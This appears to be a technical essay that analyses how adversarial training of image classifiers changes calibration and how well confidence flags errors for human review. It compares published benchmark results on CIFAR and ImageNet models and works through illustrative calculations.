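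At $x = 1$ the true probability of class +1 is 88%, but the adversarially trained model assigns it 73%. In this example, adversarial training affects only confidence. Both models choose class +1 whenever $x$ is positive, so they make the same errors on clean inputs and under any attack.

That is enough to disrupt escalation. The table shows what happens when an attacker shifts every input a given distance towards the wrong class, using a threshold of 0.8.

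| Shift | Errors before review | Ordinary: escalated | Ordinary: selective risk | Adversarial: escalated | Adversarial: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 33.4% | 6.8% | 64.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 46.0% | 21.6% | 78.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 40.1% | 49.8% | 34.4% | 82.1% | 28.5% |

On clean inputs, the adversarially trained model escalates nearly twice as many cases as the ordinary model, an increase of 308 per 1,000. Its accepted answers are more reliable, but the extra cases contain only about 37 errors, too few to make reviewing them worthwhile. A threshold of 0.8 is right when one error is as bad as five reviews, so 308 extra reviews would have to catch about 62 errors to be justified.

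The problem is easy to fix here because both models rank cases in the same order, by their distance from zero. Lowering the adversarially trained model's threshold from 0.8 to 0.67 makes it escalate exactly the cases that the ordinary model escalates at 0.8.

### Inside and outside the budget

If the attacker shifts every input by $s$, the correct log-odds become $2(1-s)x$. The adversarially trained model always uses $2(1-\varepsilon)x$, as if the attacker had shifted every input by the full training budget $\varepsilon$, so its confidence is right only when $s = \varepsilon$.

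The adversarially trained model is underconfident when attacks are absent or weaker than those it was trained on, and overconfident when they are stronger. Suppose an attacker shifts inputs by 0.75 and a shifted input arrives at $x = 1$. The true probability of class +1 is now 62%, but the adversarially trained model assigns it 73% and the ordinary model 88%, so training has reduced the overconfidence without removing it. Accepting only answers with confidence of at least 0.8 should keep each one's chance of error at or below 20%, but under this attack 28.5% of the adversarially trained model's accepted answers are wrong.

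*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence and neglects correct answers given with too little confidence. In the one-input case, adversarial training also causes the underconfidence. No single temperature can calibrate the model on both clean and attacked inputs, because doubling the log-odds would correct its confidence on clean inputs but make it as overconfident as the ordinary model on attacked ones.

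### Why the ranking can suffer too

With several inputs, adversarial training can also change the order of the cases. Suppose that feature $j$ has mean $y\mu_j$ and variance 1, that the features are independent within each class, and that the attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A positive weight $w_j$ then adds $w_j\mu_j$ to the average score for the right class, while the attacker can subtract $w_j\varepsilon$. If the signal $\mu_j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the feature costs more than it contributes, and training gives it no weight. For positive signals, the logistic solution is

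$$w_j = 2\max(\mu_j-\varepsilon,\;0)$$

Dobriban and colleagues prove that this pattern, called soft-thresholding, gives the best linear classifier against such an attacker. They also show that any strictly decreasing loss leads to the same weights, apart from overall scale, when the linear classifier has no constant term.

Suppose there is one strong feature with a signal of 1 and ten weak features with a signal of 0.4 each, and the budget is again 0.5. A model with ordinary training uses all eleven features, while a model with adversarial training uses only the strong one. The table compares the two models on clean inputs and on inputs with every feature shifted by 0.5 towards the wrong class.

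| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| AUROC, clean | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, shifted | 52.5% | 69.1% |
| AUROC, shifted | 0.52 | 0.66 |

AUROC on clean inputs drops from 0.92 to 0.80 at least partly because the adversarially trained model's confidence doesn't depend on the weak features, which still carry information about its errors. Less accurate models often rank their errors worse, but lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop, since a separate score using all eleven features could rank this model's clean errors with an AUROC of about 0.98. No new threshold or rescaling can recover the missing information, because both work only with the model's confidence.

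Ignoring the weak features helps under attack. A shift of 0.5 turns a signal of 0.4 into −0.1, so each weak feature now points slightly towards the wrong answer. Adversarial training can therefore worsen the ranking on clean inputs and improve it on attacked ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in small adversarially trained models that estimate confidence from a larger model's internal states. None of these small models was both informative on clean inputs and robust under attack.

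The calculation proves that adversarial training can discard useful information, but it does not show how much a real network loses, because image classifiers are not linear and their inputs do not follow bell curves.

### Training may remove the errors that were easy to flag

Another possibility is that robustness training mostly corrects errors that escalation would have caught anyway. A low-confidence wrong answer is usually close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the model can correct it, while a high-confidence wrong answer needs a larger change.

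Model A in the earlier invented example made 100 errors, 80 below the threshold and 20 above it. Suppose training corrects 40 of the 80 and changes no other answers and no confidence scores. Reviewers then see 40 of the 60 remaining errors, so the share they catch falls from 80% to 67%. They still read 200 cases, but the proportion that are errors falls from two in five to one in five.

The system still accepts 20 errors, so it is no worse off, even though the model looks worse at flagging its errors and its AUROC may fall. If training only turns wrong answers into right ones at the same confidence, the number of accepted errors cannot rise at any coverage, so AUGRC cannot get worse.

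A direct test would compare an ordinarily trained model with an adversarially trained one on the same images, and record how confident the first model was in each error that the second corrected. Sournac and colleagues report totals for whole test sets, which allow only an indirect test. If accuracy rises and AUGRC still gets worse, removing easy errors can't be the whole explanation.

### A penalty for changing the output

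Some training methods reward stability as well as correct answers. The best-known is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed to let developers balance clean accuracy against robustness. Its objective has two terms:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left\{ \mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big) \right\}$$

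The first term compares the model's output on the clean input $X$ with the label $Y$. The second, weighted by $1/\lambda$, compares the model's output on $X$ with its output on the altered input $X'$. Plain adversarial training instead compares the output on $X'$ with the label.

The second term does not contain the label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The label's absence may be a drawback for escalation, however. If the model gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence on the clean input, the term favours the same wrong answer with similar confidence on the altered input.

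In the two-class version, the second term falls as the product of the two scores rises. Scores of −3 and −3 therefore get a smaller penalty than −1 and −1, even if the correct class is positive. The first term counteracts this, but only on the training examples. If developers use a measure of difference that is zero whenever the outputs match, the second term no longer favours high confidence, but it still treats a stable wrong answer the same as a stable right one.

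This hypothesis predicts the most harm on inputs the model already gets wrong before an attack. Giving the second term more weight tends to increase the number of these inputs. On CIFAR-10, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%, but the error rate on unattacked inputs rose from 8.7% to 18.3%.

The comparison by Sournac and colleagues offers some support. With Cutout augmentation, TRADES was more accurate than plain adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images (85.6% against 84.4%) but had a worse AUGRC (0.033 against 0.031). Removing easy errors could not produce both results. On attacked images, TRADES was again slightly more accurate with a worse AUGRC (0.125 against 0.122), but this AUGRC difference was about as large as the variation between training runs.

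The two methods differ in more than the penalty, since plain adversarial training never fits clean images directly. A consistency penalty also need not harm the ranking. Sournac and colleagues' own method applies one to the logarithm of the evidence that the network assigns to each class. Its average AUGRC over clean and attacked images was 0.067. When they applied the penalty to the class probabilities instead, AUGRC rose to 0.104 and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.6%. The effect seems to depend on which output the penalty keeps stable.

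### Memorising labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training makes the one-input model less confident, but it can make a large network more confident because the network can memorise individual training examples.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) examines the labels used in this training. Developers alter an image and keep its old label, although the alteration may have made the image more ambiguous. Suppose the correct probabilities for the altered image are 90% for the original class and 10% for the others. If all such images keep the original label with full certainty, this is like having 10% wrong labels. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this label noise, and the bound's main term grows with the perturbation budget and with the ambiguity of the original data.

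The one-input case contains the same noise. After shifts of 0.5, 27% of the training inputs at $x = 1$ belong to class −1. The logistic model has only one weight, so it cannot fit them individually, and its confidence there is 73%. A network with millions of weights can assign nearly 100% confidence to each training image's given label. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise argues that images close to a class boundary should get lower confidence under attack, but that labels giving all the probability to one class push their confidence up.

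If this is right, overconfidence should grow late in training, when networks memorise most. In a related, known pattern called robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also tracked confidence in *Soften to Defend* and found that it rose on both right and wrong answers as training went on. The table shows ECE under two attacks, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. One is projected gradient descent, the familiar training attack, and the other is Square, which uses only the model's outputs.

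| ECE under attack | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Square | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy, but a ResNet-18 in the same work lost only about nine percentage points of accuracy under projected gradient descent between the two checkpoints. Higher confidence probably accounts for most of the rest.

The network seems to have memorised the training images and their altered versions, and its confidence carried over badly to new images. If the main problem were overfitting to the particular attack used in training, ECE should have been much lower under that attack than under Square, but by the end of training it was high under both. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, observed the same gap between training and new images.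 At the end of training, their model assigned attacked training images overwhelmingly to the correct class but did far less well on attacked test images. The gap was much smaller at the best checkpoint.

Experimental evidence also suggests that the labels contribute. Dong and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of attacked CIFAR-10 images, without generating new attacks during training. The network still overfitted when the perturbations were fairly large, but it did not when trained on images with random noise instead, even at a noise level of 80/255, far above the usual attack budget of 8/255. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* likewise found no robust overfitting with small budgets. When Yu and colleagues used softer labels based partly on the network's own earlier predictions, ECE under projected gradient descent stayed near 0.10 to the end of training.

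Memorisation is therefore the best tested of these explanations, at least for calibration. It implies that stopping adversarial training early can matter as much as the choice of method. None of these experiments measured how many errors would pass a fixed confidence threshold, and higher confidence on all answers could leave their ranking by confidence unchanged.

### Easily attacked inputs and poor calibration

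One finding suggests that robustness training might improve calibration. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest alteration that would change a classifier's answer on each test image. It sorted the images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack, then compared confidence with accuracy on the unaltered images in each group.

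On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks were less confident and less accurate on easily attacked images, but their confidence was always higher than their accuracy. The gap was generally largest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack. The one exception was ImageNet's most easily attacked group, which was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this. When they retrained the networks several times, predictions also varied more from run to run on easily attacked images.

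Qin and colleagues compared different images within ordinarily trained networks. They did not compare the same images before and after adversarial training, so their results don't show that making inputs harder to attack will correct the model's confidence. An ambiguous image may be both easy to attack and hard to judge, and moving the class boundary further away does not make it less ambiguous.

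The one-input case shows that equally robust models can differ in calibration. An attacker needs exactly the same shift to change either model's answer, yet only the ordinary model is calibrated on clean inputs. Qin and colleagues used their finding to decide how much to soften each training image's label, which changes confidence directly instead of relying on robustness to improve it.

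## Are adversarially trained image classifiers better or worse calibrated?

Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to be less overconfident than ordinary ones, but they are not reliably better calibrated. Their calibration is often slightly worse on clean images but often better on distorted ones, partly because they make fewer mistakes on those.

Three studies of adversarially trained image classifiers seem to disagree about calibration. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) concluded that adversarial training reduces overconfidence even on clean images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) found slightly worse calibration on clean images and much better calibration on distorted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025; not the geospatial study of the same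 name) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers and found a weak tendency towards worse calibration with adversarial training. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different measures and different images.

### Less overconfident does not mean better calibrated

Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as a model's average confidence in its wrong answers, $o$. They measure underconfidence, $u$, as the amount by which its average confidence in right answers falls short of 1. Together with accuracy ($acc$), these two numbers set limits on the expected calibration error (ECE):

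$$\big|(1-acc)\,o - acc\,u\big| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; (1-acc)\,o + acc\,u$$

The expression on the left is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The upper limit holds because the gap in a bin can't exceed the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

In an invented example, a standard model is right on 95% of cases, with an average confidence of 0.98 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. An adversarially trained model is right on 85% of cases, with an average confidence of 0.70 when it is right and 0.50 when it is wrong. The second model is far less overconfident on wrong answers, but its ECE is at least 0.18, compared with at most 0.06 for the standard model, because most of its answers are right and it has low confidence in them. If an operator kept sending answers with confidence below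 0.95 to reviewers, at least a quarter of the second model's right answers would be sent.

### Seventy-one robust models and their standard counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Most classify CIFAR-10 images. For each CIFAR architecture, they trained a second network without adversarial examples. They compared the models' confidence on clean images and on images altered by two attacks, projected gradient descent and Square, which uses only the model's outputs.

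On CIFAR-10, the standard models were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, while the robust models were less confident in both. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the standard models became more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models are consistently less overconfident but "not always better calibrated", especially on clean data.

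They also report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the standard models and 0.19 for the robust ones. These can't be ordinary ECE values. Most of the standard models were about 95% accurate. By the upper limit above, a model that accurate could have an ECE of 0.67 only if its confidence in right answers averaged about 0.35 or lower, but these models were highly confident.

The paper's definition of calibration error is a likely explanation. It raises each gap between confidence and accuracy to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. Ordinary ECE uses $p = 1$, while a very large $p$ gives roughly the largest gap at any confidence level. Grabinski and colleagues do not state which $p$ they used, so their averages are not safely comparable with ECE values from other work.

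The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the robust models were trained on extra data that their standard counterparts didn't have, and extra data can improve calibration by itself. Hesse and colleagues found that training on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet training set, lowered the calibration score (lower is better) from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for transformers.

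Architecture also affects calibration. Two designs had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. One normalises the network's internal features and final weights, and the other averages three separately pretrained networks. Both were underconfident in their right answers and about equally confident in right and wrong answers, so their low confidence did not make them well calibrated.

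### Whether confidence reveals the errors

Grabinski and colleagues also tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters more directly for escalation. On clean images, it did so about equally well on average for standard and robust models. Under projected gradient descent attacks, confidence still helped identify the robust models' errors but failed for the standard models. The table gives the AUROC for error detection in six CIFAR-10 networks.

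| Network | Clean | Projected gradient descent | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, robust with modified pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wide ResNet, robust with learned activations | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that, in about 91% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has higher confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would then remove right answers first. This is unsurprising, because projected gradient descent searches for inputs that raise the loss, and a confident wrong answer has a high loss.

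Robust models have an advantage in this test because most were trained on the same kind of attack. The Square attack is a better test of whether the advantage carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but Grabinski and colleagues describe its results inconsistently. In their introduction and discussion, they say robust models flag errors no better than standard ones under Square, and suggest that adversarial training overfits to familiar attacks. In their results section, they say robust models can better predict whether an answer is right.

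Results from the six networks support the second statement, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for the robust models and 0.83 to 0.91 for the standard ones. But the average precision-recall curves, which also measure how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, are almost the same for both groups. The robust networks' scores are also higher under attack than on clean images, which is surprising because attacks usually make errors harder to recognise. The safest reading is that robust models have little or no average advantage under Square, although some may do much better.

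The attack may also have been too weak on the CIFAR images, where standard models matched or exceeded the accuracy of robust models. On ImageNet, the Square attack reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, while five robust models kept between 42% and 61%. The standard model's confidence best separated correct from incorrect predictions on clean ImageNet images, while the largest robust model's confidence did so best under both attacks. This comparison includes only one standard model and five robust ones, so it is weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers in general.

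Network components also seem to affect error detection. The robust ResNet-18 scored better with pooling layers designed to shrink its internal picture of an image without distorting it. Learned activation functions, which let training adjust how units respond to their inputs, had a similar effect in the Wide ResNet, but only one model on RobustBench used them. Neither change made much difference on images with ordinary distortions.

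### A small budget improves calibration on distorted images

Kireev and colleagues studied distortions such as noise, blur and fog, which nobody designs to fool a particular model. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose the perturbation budget that gave the best accuracy on distorted images. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, they chose 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. They chose the same budget when they used four other kinds of distortion to select it.

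They compared three forms of adversarial training. One limits the change to each pixel, and another limits the overall size of the change. The third, which they call relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), also alters the outputs of the network's inner layers. It approximates training on images that look similar to the original but fool the model, and it takes less computation. In the table, the results for distorted images are averaged over 15 distortions and five severity levels.

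| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, distorted | ECE, distorted | ECE, distorted, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 2.9% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 93.3% | 3.9% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial, overall limit | 93.6% | 3.7% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 4.0% | 84.1% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

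Before temperature scaling, ECE changes nearly in proportion to the error rate. On distorted images, ECE divided by the error rate is 0.65 for the standard model and 0.62 to 0.63 for the adversarially trained models. On clean images, it is 0.59 for the standard model and 0.58 for the adversarially trained models. Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved calibration on distorted images by reducing errors, and worsened it on clean images by increasing errors.

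The RLAT model may be about as confident in its remaining errors as the standard model is in its own. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On distorted images, it would then rise slightly, from 91.2% for the standard model to 94.0% for RLAT. Average confidence in wrong answers would be at least 65% for the standard model and 62% for RLAT. These lower limits don't show how many errors would pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

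Adversarially trained models had the further advantage that temperature scaling carried over better from clean images to distorted ones. When Kireev and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images and applied it to distorted ones, the ratio of ECE to error rate fell to 0.44 for the standard model and to between 0.32 and 0.38 for the others. Even after scaling, all the models had a higher ECE on distorted images than they had on clean ones before scaling.

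The average also hides large differences between distortions. Adversarial training with an overall limit raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 83.4%, but lowered it from 88.5% to 77.5% in fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% under changed contrast. Grabinski and colleagues found that their robust models tended to detect errors better overall on distorted images, but worse when the distortion changed the colours, as with fog, brightness and contrast. A camera system that often operates in fog could therefore become less accurate and worse at detecting errors, even if its average results improved.

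The benefits were smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on distorted images rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, so differences in calibration came mostly from differences in confidence.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, distorted | ECE, distorted | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 47.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
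| Adversarial, overall limit | 48.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| RLAT | 48.8% | 9.1% | 5.4% |

Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel made calibration worse both before and after scaling. With a limit on the total change to the image, it made almost no difference after scaling. Only RLAT improved calibration in both cases, by at most about one percentage point.

Temperature scaling worsened calibration in one case. Kireev and colleagues also tested Fast PAT, an adversarial training method that limits how different an altered image can look from the original. On distorted ImageNet-100 images, scaling raised the Fast PAT model's ECE from 8.0% to 12.7%, probably because the model was underconfident on clean images, as in the one-input case.

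Some simpler methods matched or beat adversarial training. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images reduced ECE on distorted images to 9.1%, although the test distortions included the same kind of noise. Adding noise to every training image gave a higher ECE of 13.2%, because the model adapted to one strength of noise and did worse at others. AugMix, which uses no noise, reached 6.9%.

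### Matched pairs among 326 ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, including calibration on clean images. Their calibration score is the geometric mean of ordinary ECE and a second error that compares confidence and accuracy separately for each class. The second error is usually tiny with 1,000 classes, because a model gives most classes almost no probability on any given image. A score of 0.0056 therefore does not mean an ECE of 0.56%.

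Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models, each consisting of an adversarially trained model and a standard one with the same or a similar architecture. With adversarial training, the average calibration score rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 (higher is worse), and accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The calibration result had a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They call it a trend in their main discussion, which is all the evidence supports, but state without qualification in an appendix that adversarial training impairs calibration.

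Their results for individual models show where the increase comes from. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and Swin and ViT are vision transformers.

| Architecture | Pairs | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| ConvNeXt, average | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Swin, base size | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0083 |
| ViT, base size | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0072 |
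| ViT, small size | 1 | 0.0043 | 0.0081 |

The three transformer pairs account for the whole average increase. Their average score rose from 0.0036 to 0.0079, while the average for the eight convolutional pairs stayed at 0.0064. Three pairs are too few to establish that adversarial training harms transformers in particular, and the models may also differ in other parts of their training. But the average over all 11 pairs is a poor predictor of what will happen to any one architecture.

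Across all 326 models, robustness and calibration error had a rank correlation of 0.07, with a p-value of 0.23. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because only about a dozen of the models had used it. The measure of robustness, the share of a model's clean accuracy that survives two gradient attacks, was also lenient. Models that followed a long training recipe without adversarial examples scored 0.47, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, they scored 0.05, while the adversarially trained models scored 0.68.

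To find out why their result differed from the earlier one, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on three ResNets similar to those Grabinski and colleagues had used for ImageNet. The average ECE was 0.27 for the standard models and 0.09 for the robust ones, which agrees with the earlier finding. They concluded that the choice of models explains the conflict.

This explanation is incomplete. In Hesse and colleagues' results for individual models, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 both have worse calibration scores after adversarial training. The two comparisons use different measures, which could move in opposite directions, but they don't explain the discrepancy. An average ECE of 0.27 is also surprisingly high for standard ResNets. The same appendix gives 0.05 for ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family.

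### How the budget and the test images change the answer

The size of the perturbation budget helps explain why the results differ. Kireev and colleagues found that ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 images tended to fall as the budget grew, even after accuracy started to decline. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy on these images was 73.8%, slightly below the standard model's. Fewer errors therefore can't explain a lower ECE at that budget, so the model must have become less confident.

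Small and large budgets therefore seem to affect calibration differently. Training at 1/255 mainly changed the number of errors, while larger budgets seem to lower confidence. The models on RobustBench usually train with larger budgets, and they are less confident in both right and wrong answers. On clean images, this can make them underconfident, which may be why the three RobustBench models that Obadinma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 were poorly calibrated even before any attack.

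Training time also matters at large budgets, where Yu and colleagues measured a rise in ECE late in training. Two models with the same architecture and budget can therefore differ greatly in calibration if their developers stopped training at different points. Kireev and colleagues always used the final model, but this was probably less of a problem at their small budgets.

The test images matter just as much. Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on clean images, where Kireev and colleagues also found a slight deterioration. Grabinski and colleagues found the clearest advantages under gradient attacks, so tests on clean images cannot detect them.

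Keeping the old threshold after replacing a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one could therefore cause either of two problems. If the new model was trained against small perturbations, its confidence on clean images may stay about as high while errors become slightly more common, so more errors could pass without review. If it was trained against large perturbations, its confidence may fall even on correct answers, and reviewers would receive many cases the model got right. Testing on labelled clean images would reveal either problem and let the operator choose a new threshold, but it would not show whether that threshold still works in fog or under attack.

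## Do adversarially trained models still flag their own errors?

Adversarially trained image classifiers still tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a confidence threshold can catch many of their errors. But newer versions of adversarial training, designed to raise accuracy under attack, usually make confidence a worse guide to errors than the plain version does. The clearest evidence comes from Sournac and colleagues, who compared training methods by how well each model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

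### Six training methods under the same conditions

Sournac and colleagues trained the large WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18 as classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They combined each training method with four augmentation schemes and ran every combination with three random seeds. They tested the models on clean images, on images with each of 15 kinds of distortion at five severities, and on attacked images in which each pixel could change by up to 8/255. They used AutoAttack as the main attack and projected gradient descent as a check.

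Sournac and colleagues tested six existing methods. Two were plain adversarial training and TRADES. Two more combined these with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Like TRADES, IKL-AT penalises changes in the output, but it measures them differently. TRADES-EMFF adds components meant to represent uncertainty, and they report it only for the larger network.

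For these methods, the benchmark ranks answers by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. Ranking by entropy usually gives a similar order to ranking by the top probability, but the two can differ. The table shows results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. Higher AUROC and lower AUGRC are better.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | AUROC, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
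|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 0.868 | 51.6% | 0.975 | 0.123 |
| Plain with AWP | 85.3% | 0.851 | 53.6% | 0.966 | 0.116 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 0.799 | 52.9% | 0.930 | 0.128 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 0.810 | 55.9% | 0.939 | 0.113 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 0.814 | 56.2% | 0.932 | 0.113 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 0.801 | 50.4% | 0.932 | 0.140 |

TRADES is more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but its AUGRC is worse. The two terms of the AUGRC formula explain the difference.

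| Contribution to AUGRC | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: error rate | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Attacked: poor ranking | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Clean: error rate | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Clean: poor ranking | 0.017 | 0.026 |

On attacked images, TRADES makes fewer errors, which improves its AUGRC by 0.006, but its poorer confidence ranking worsens the score by 0.011. On clean images, the two methods are nearly equally accurate, and the difference in ranking accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between their AUGRC scores of 0.028 and 0.038.

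The difference on attacked images is only about twice the variation between training runs, so it isn't strong evidence on its own. IKL-AT on the smaller network with Cutout augmentation is a clearer case. It classified 49.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 48.4% for plain adversarial training, but its AUGRC was worse, at 0.155 compared with 0.141. The AUGRC gap is more than ten times the variation between runs.

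### Where the benchmark supports its conclusions

Sournac and colleagues write that IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have comparatively weak AUGRC under attack with basic augmentation, but in their own results these two methods have the lowest (best) AUGRC of the six. Both methods do rank errors worse than plain adversarial training, as measured by AUROC, but their AUGRC is still better because they make fewer errors.

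Across the benchmark, the AUROC results are much more consistent than the AUGRC results. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and augmentation, plain adversarial training had a higher AUROC than any other existing method on both clean and distorted images. Lower accuracy can't always explain this. With the larger network and basic augmentation on CIFAR-100, TRADES and plain adversarial training were about equally accurate on clean images (60.8% and 60.6%), but their AUROCs were 0.754 and 0.828.

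The newer methods make a better system overall on some tasks but not others. IKL-AT's AUGRC, averaged over clean and attacked images, was better than plain adversarial training's in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-100, where IKL-AT was also more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its AUGRC was worse in all four comparisons with the smaller network. With the larger network, it was better under basic augmentation and AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image changes, but worse under Cutout and AugMix. These mixed results average out to a slightly worse AUGRC for IKL-AT, which Sournac and colleagues report as 0.080 against 0.079.

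A drop in AUROC from 0.868 to 0.799 can add many reviews. Suppose that, on some scale, the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of the errors, an operator would then need to review about 315 of every 1,000 clean images with plain adversarial training and 433 with TRADES. Real confidence scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the example shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review.

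### The choice of attack changes the answer

Every method in the table has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean images, although an attack should make errors harder to recognise. The likely reason is the way AutoAttack reports its results. It tries several attacks in turn, and if none of them changes the model's answer, its standard code returns the original image. The right answers in this test therefore come from unaltered images, where the model is relatively confident, and the wrong ones come from altered images. (Something similar may explain why Grabinski and colleagues' robust networks also had higher AUROCs under attack.)

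Projected gradient descent alters every image, including those the model still gets right. With 100 steps of this attack, the six methods' AUROCs fall to between 0.765 and 0.782, and plain adversarial training loses its advantage. TRADES now has a better AUGRC than plain adversarial training (0.152 against 0.159) because it is more accurate and ranks errors equally well.

Both situations could arise in use. An attacker who can check the model's answers might submit only the alterations that work, which resembles the AutoAttack test. One who can't check would alter everything. So the evidence that newer methods are worse at ranking errors under attack depends partly on the attack, but the evidence from clean and distorted images doesn't.

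For three of the methods, Sournac and colleagues also measured the share of cases a network could answer under AutoAttack while keeping its risk at 5%. With AugMix, the larger network could answer 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when trained with TRADES and AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with TRADES-EMFF.

If this means selective risk, the IKL-AT model would accept 230 of 1,000 attacked images, including about 12 errors. It would send the other 770 to people, including about 335 it had classified correctly. With an ideal ranking, it could have accepted 583 images at the same risk.

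IKL-AT's AUROC in this test was 0.91, so Sournac and colleagues go too far in concluding that, under attack, uncertainty "no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions". Coverage is low partly because 45% of the model's answers are wrong, so even modest misranking puts many errors among the accepted answers. These coverages also assume a threshold chosen on attacked images, not on clean ones.

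The benchmark compares adversarial training methods with each other but includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't measure how adversarial training itself affects the ranking. Results from Grabinski and colleagues' six networks suggest that it makes the ranking modestly worse on clean images. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.93 would have an AUGRC of about 0.005 on clean images, compared with 0.028 for plain adversarial training in the table, though most of that difference comes from lost accuracy.

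### Escalating when more than one label is plausible

A robust model can also send reviewers too many cases that it got right. Researchers have studied this problem through conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The operator chooses a target, such as 90%, and the sets then contain the right label at least that often on average. This guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set up the method.

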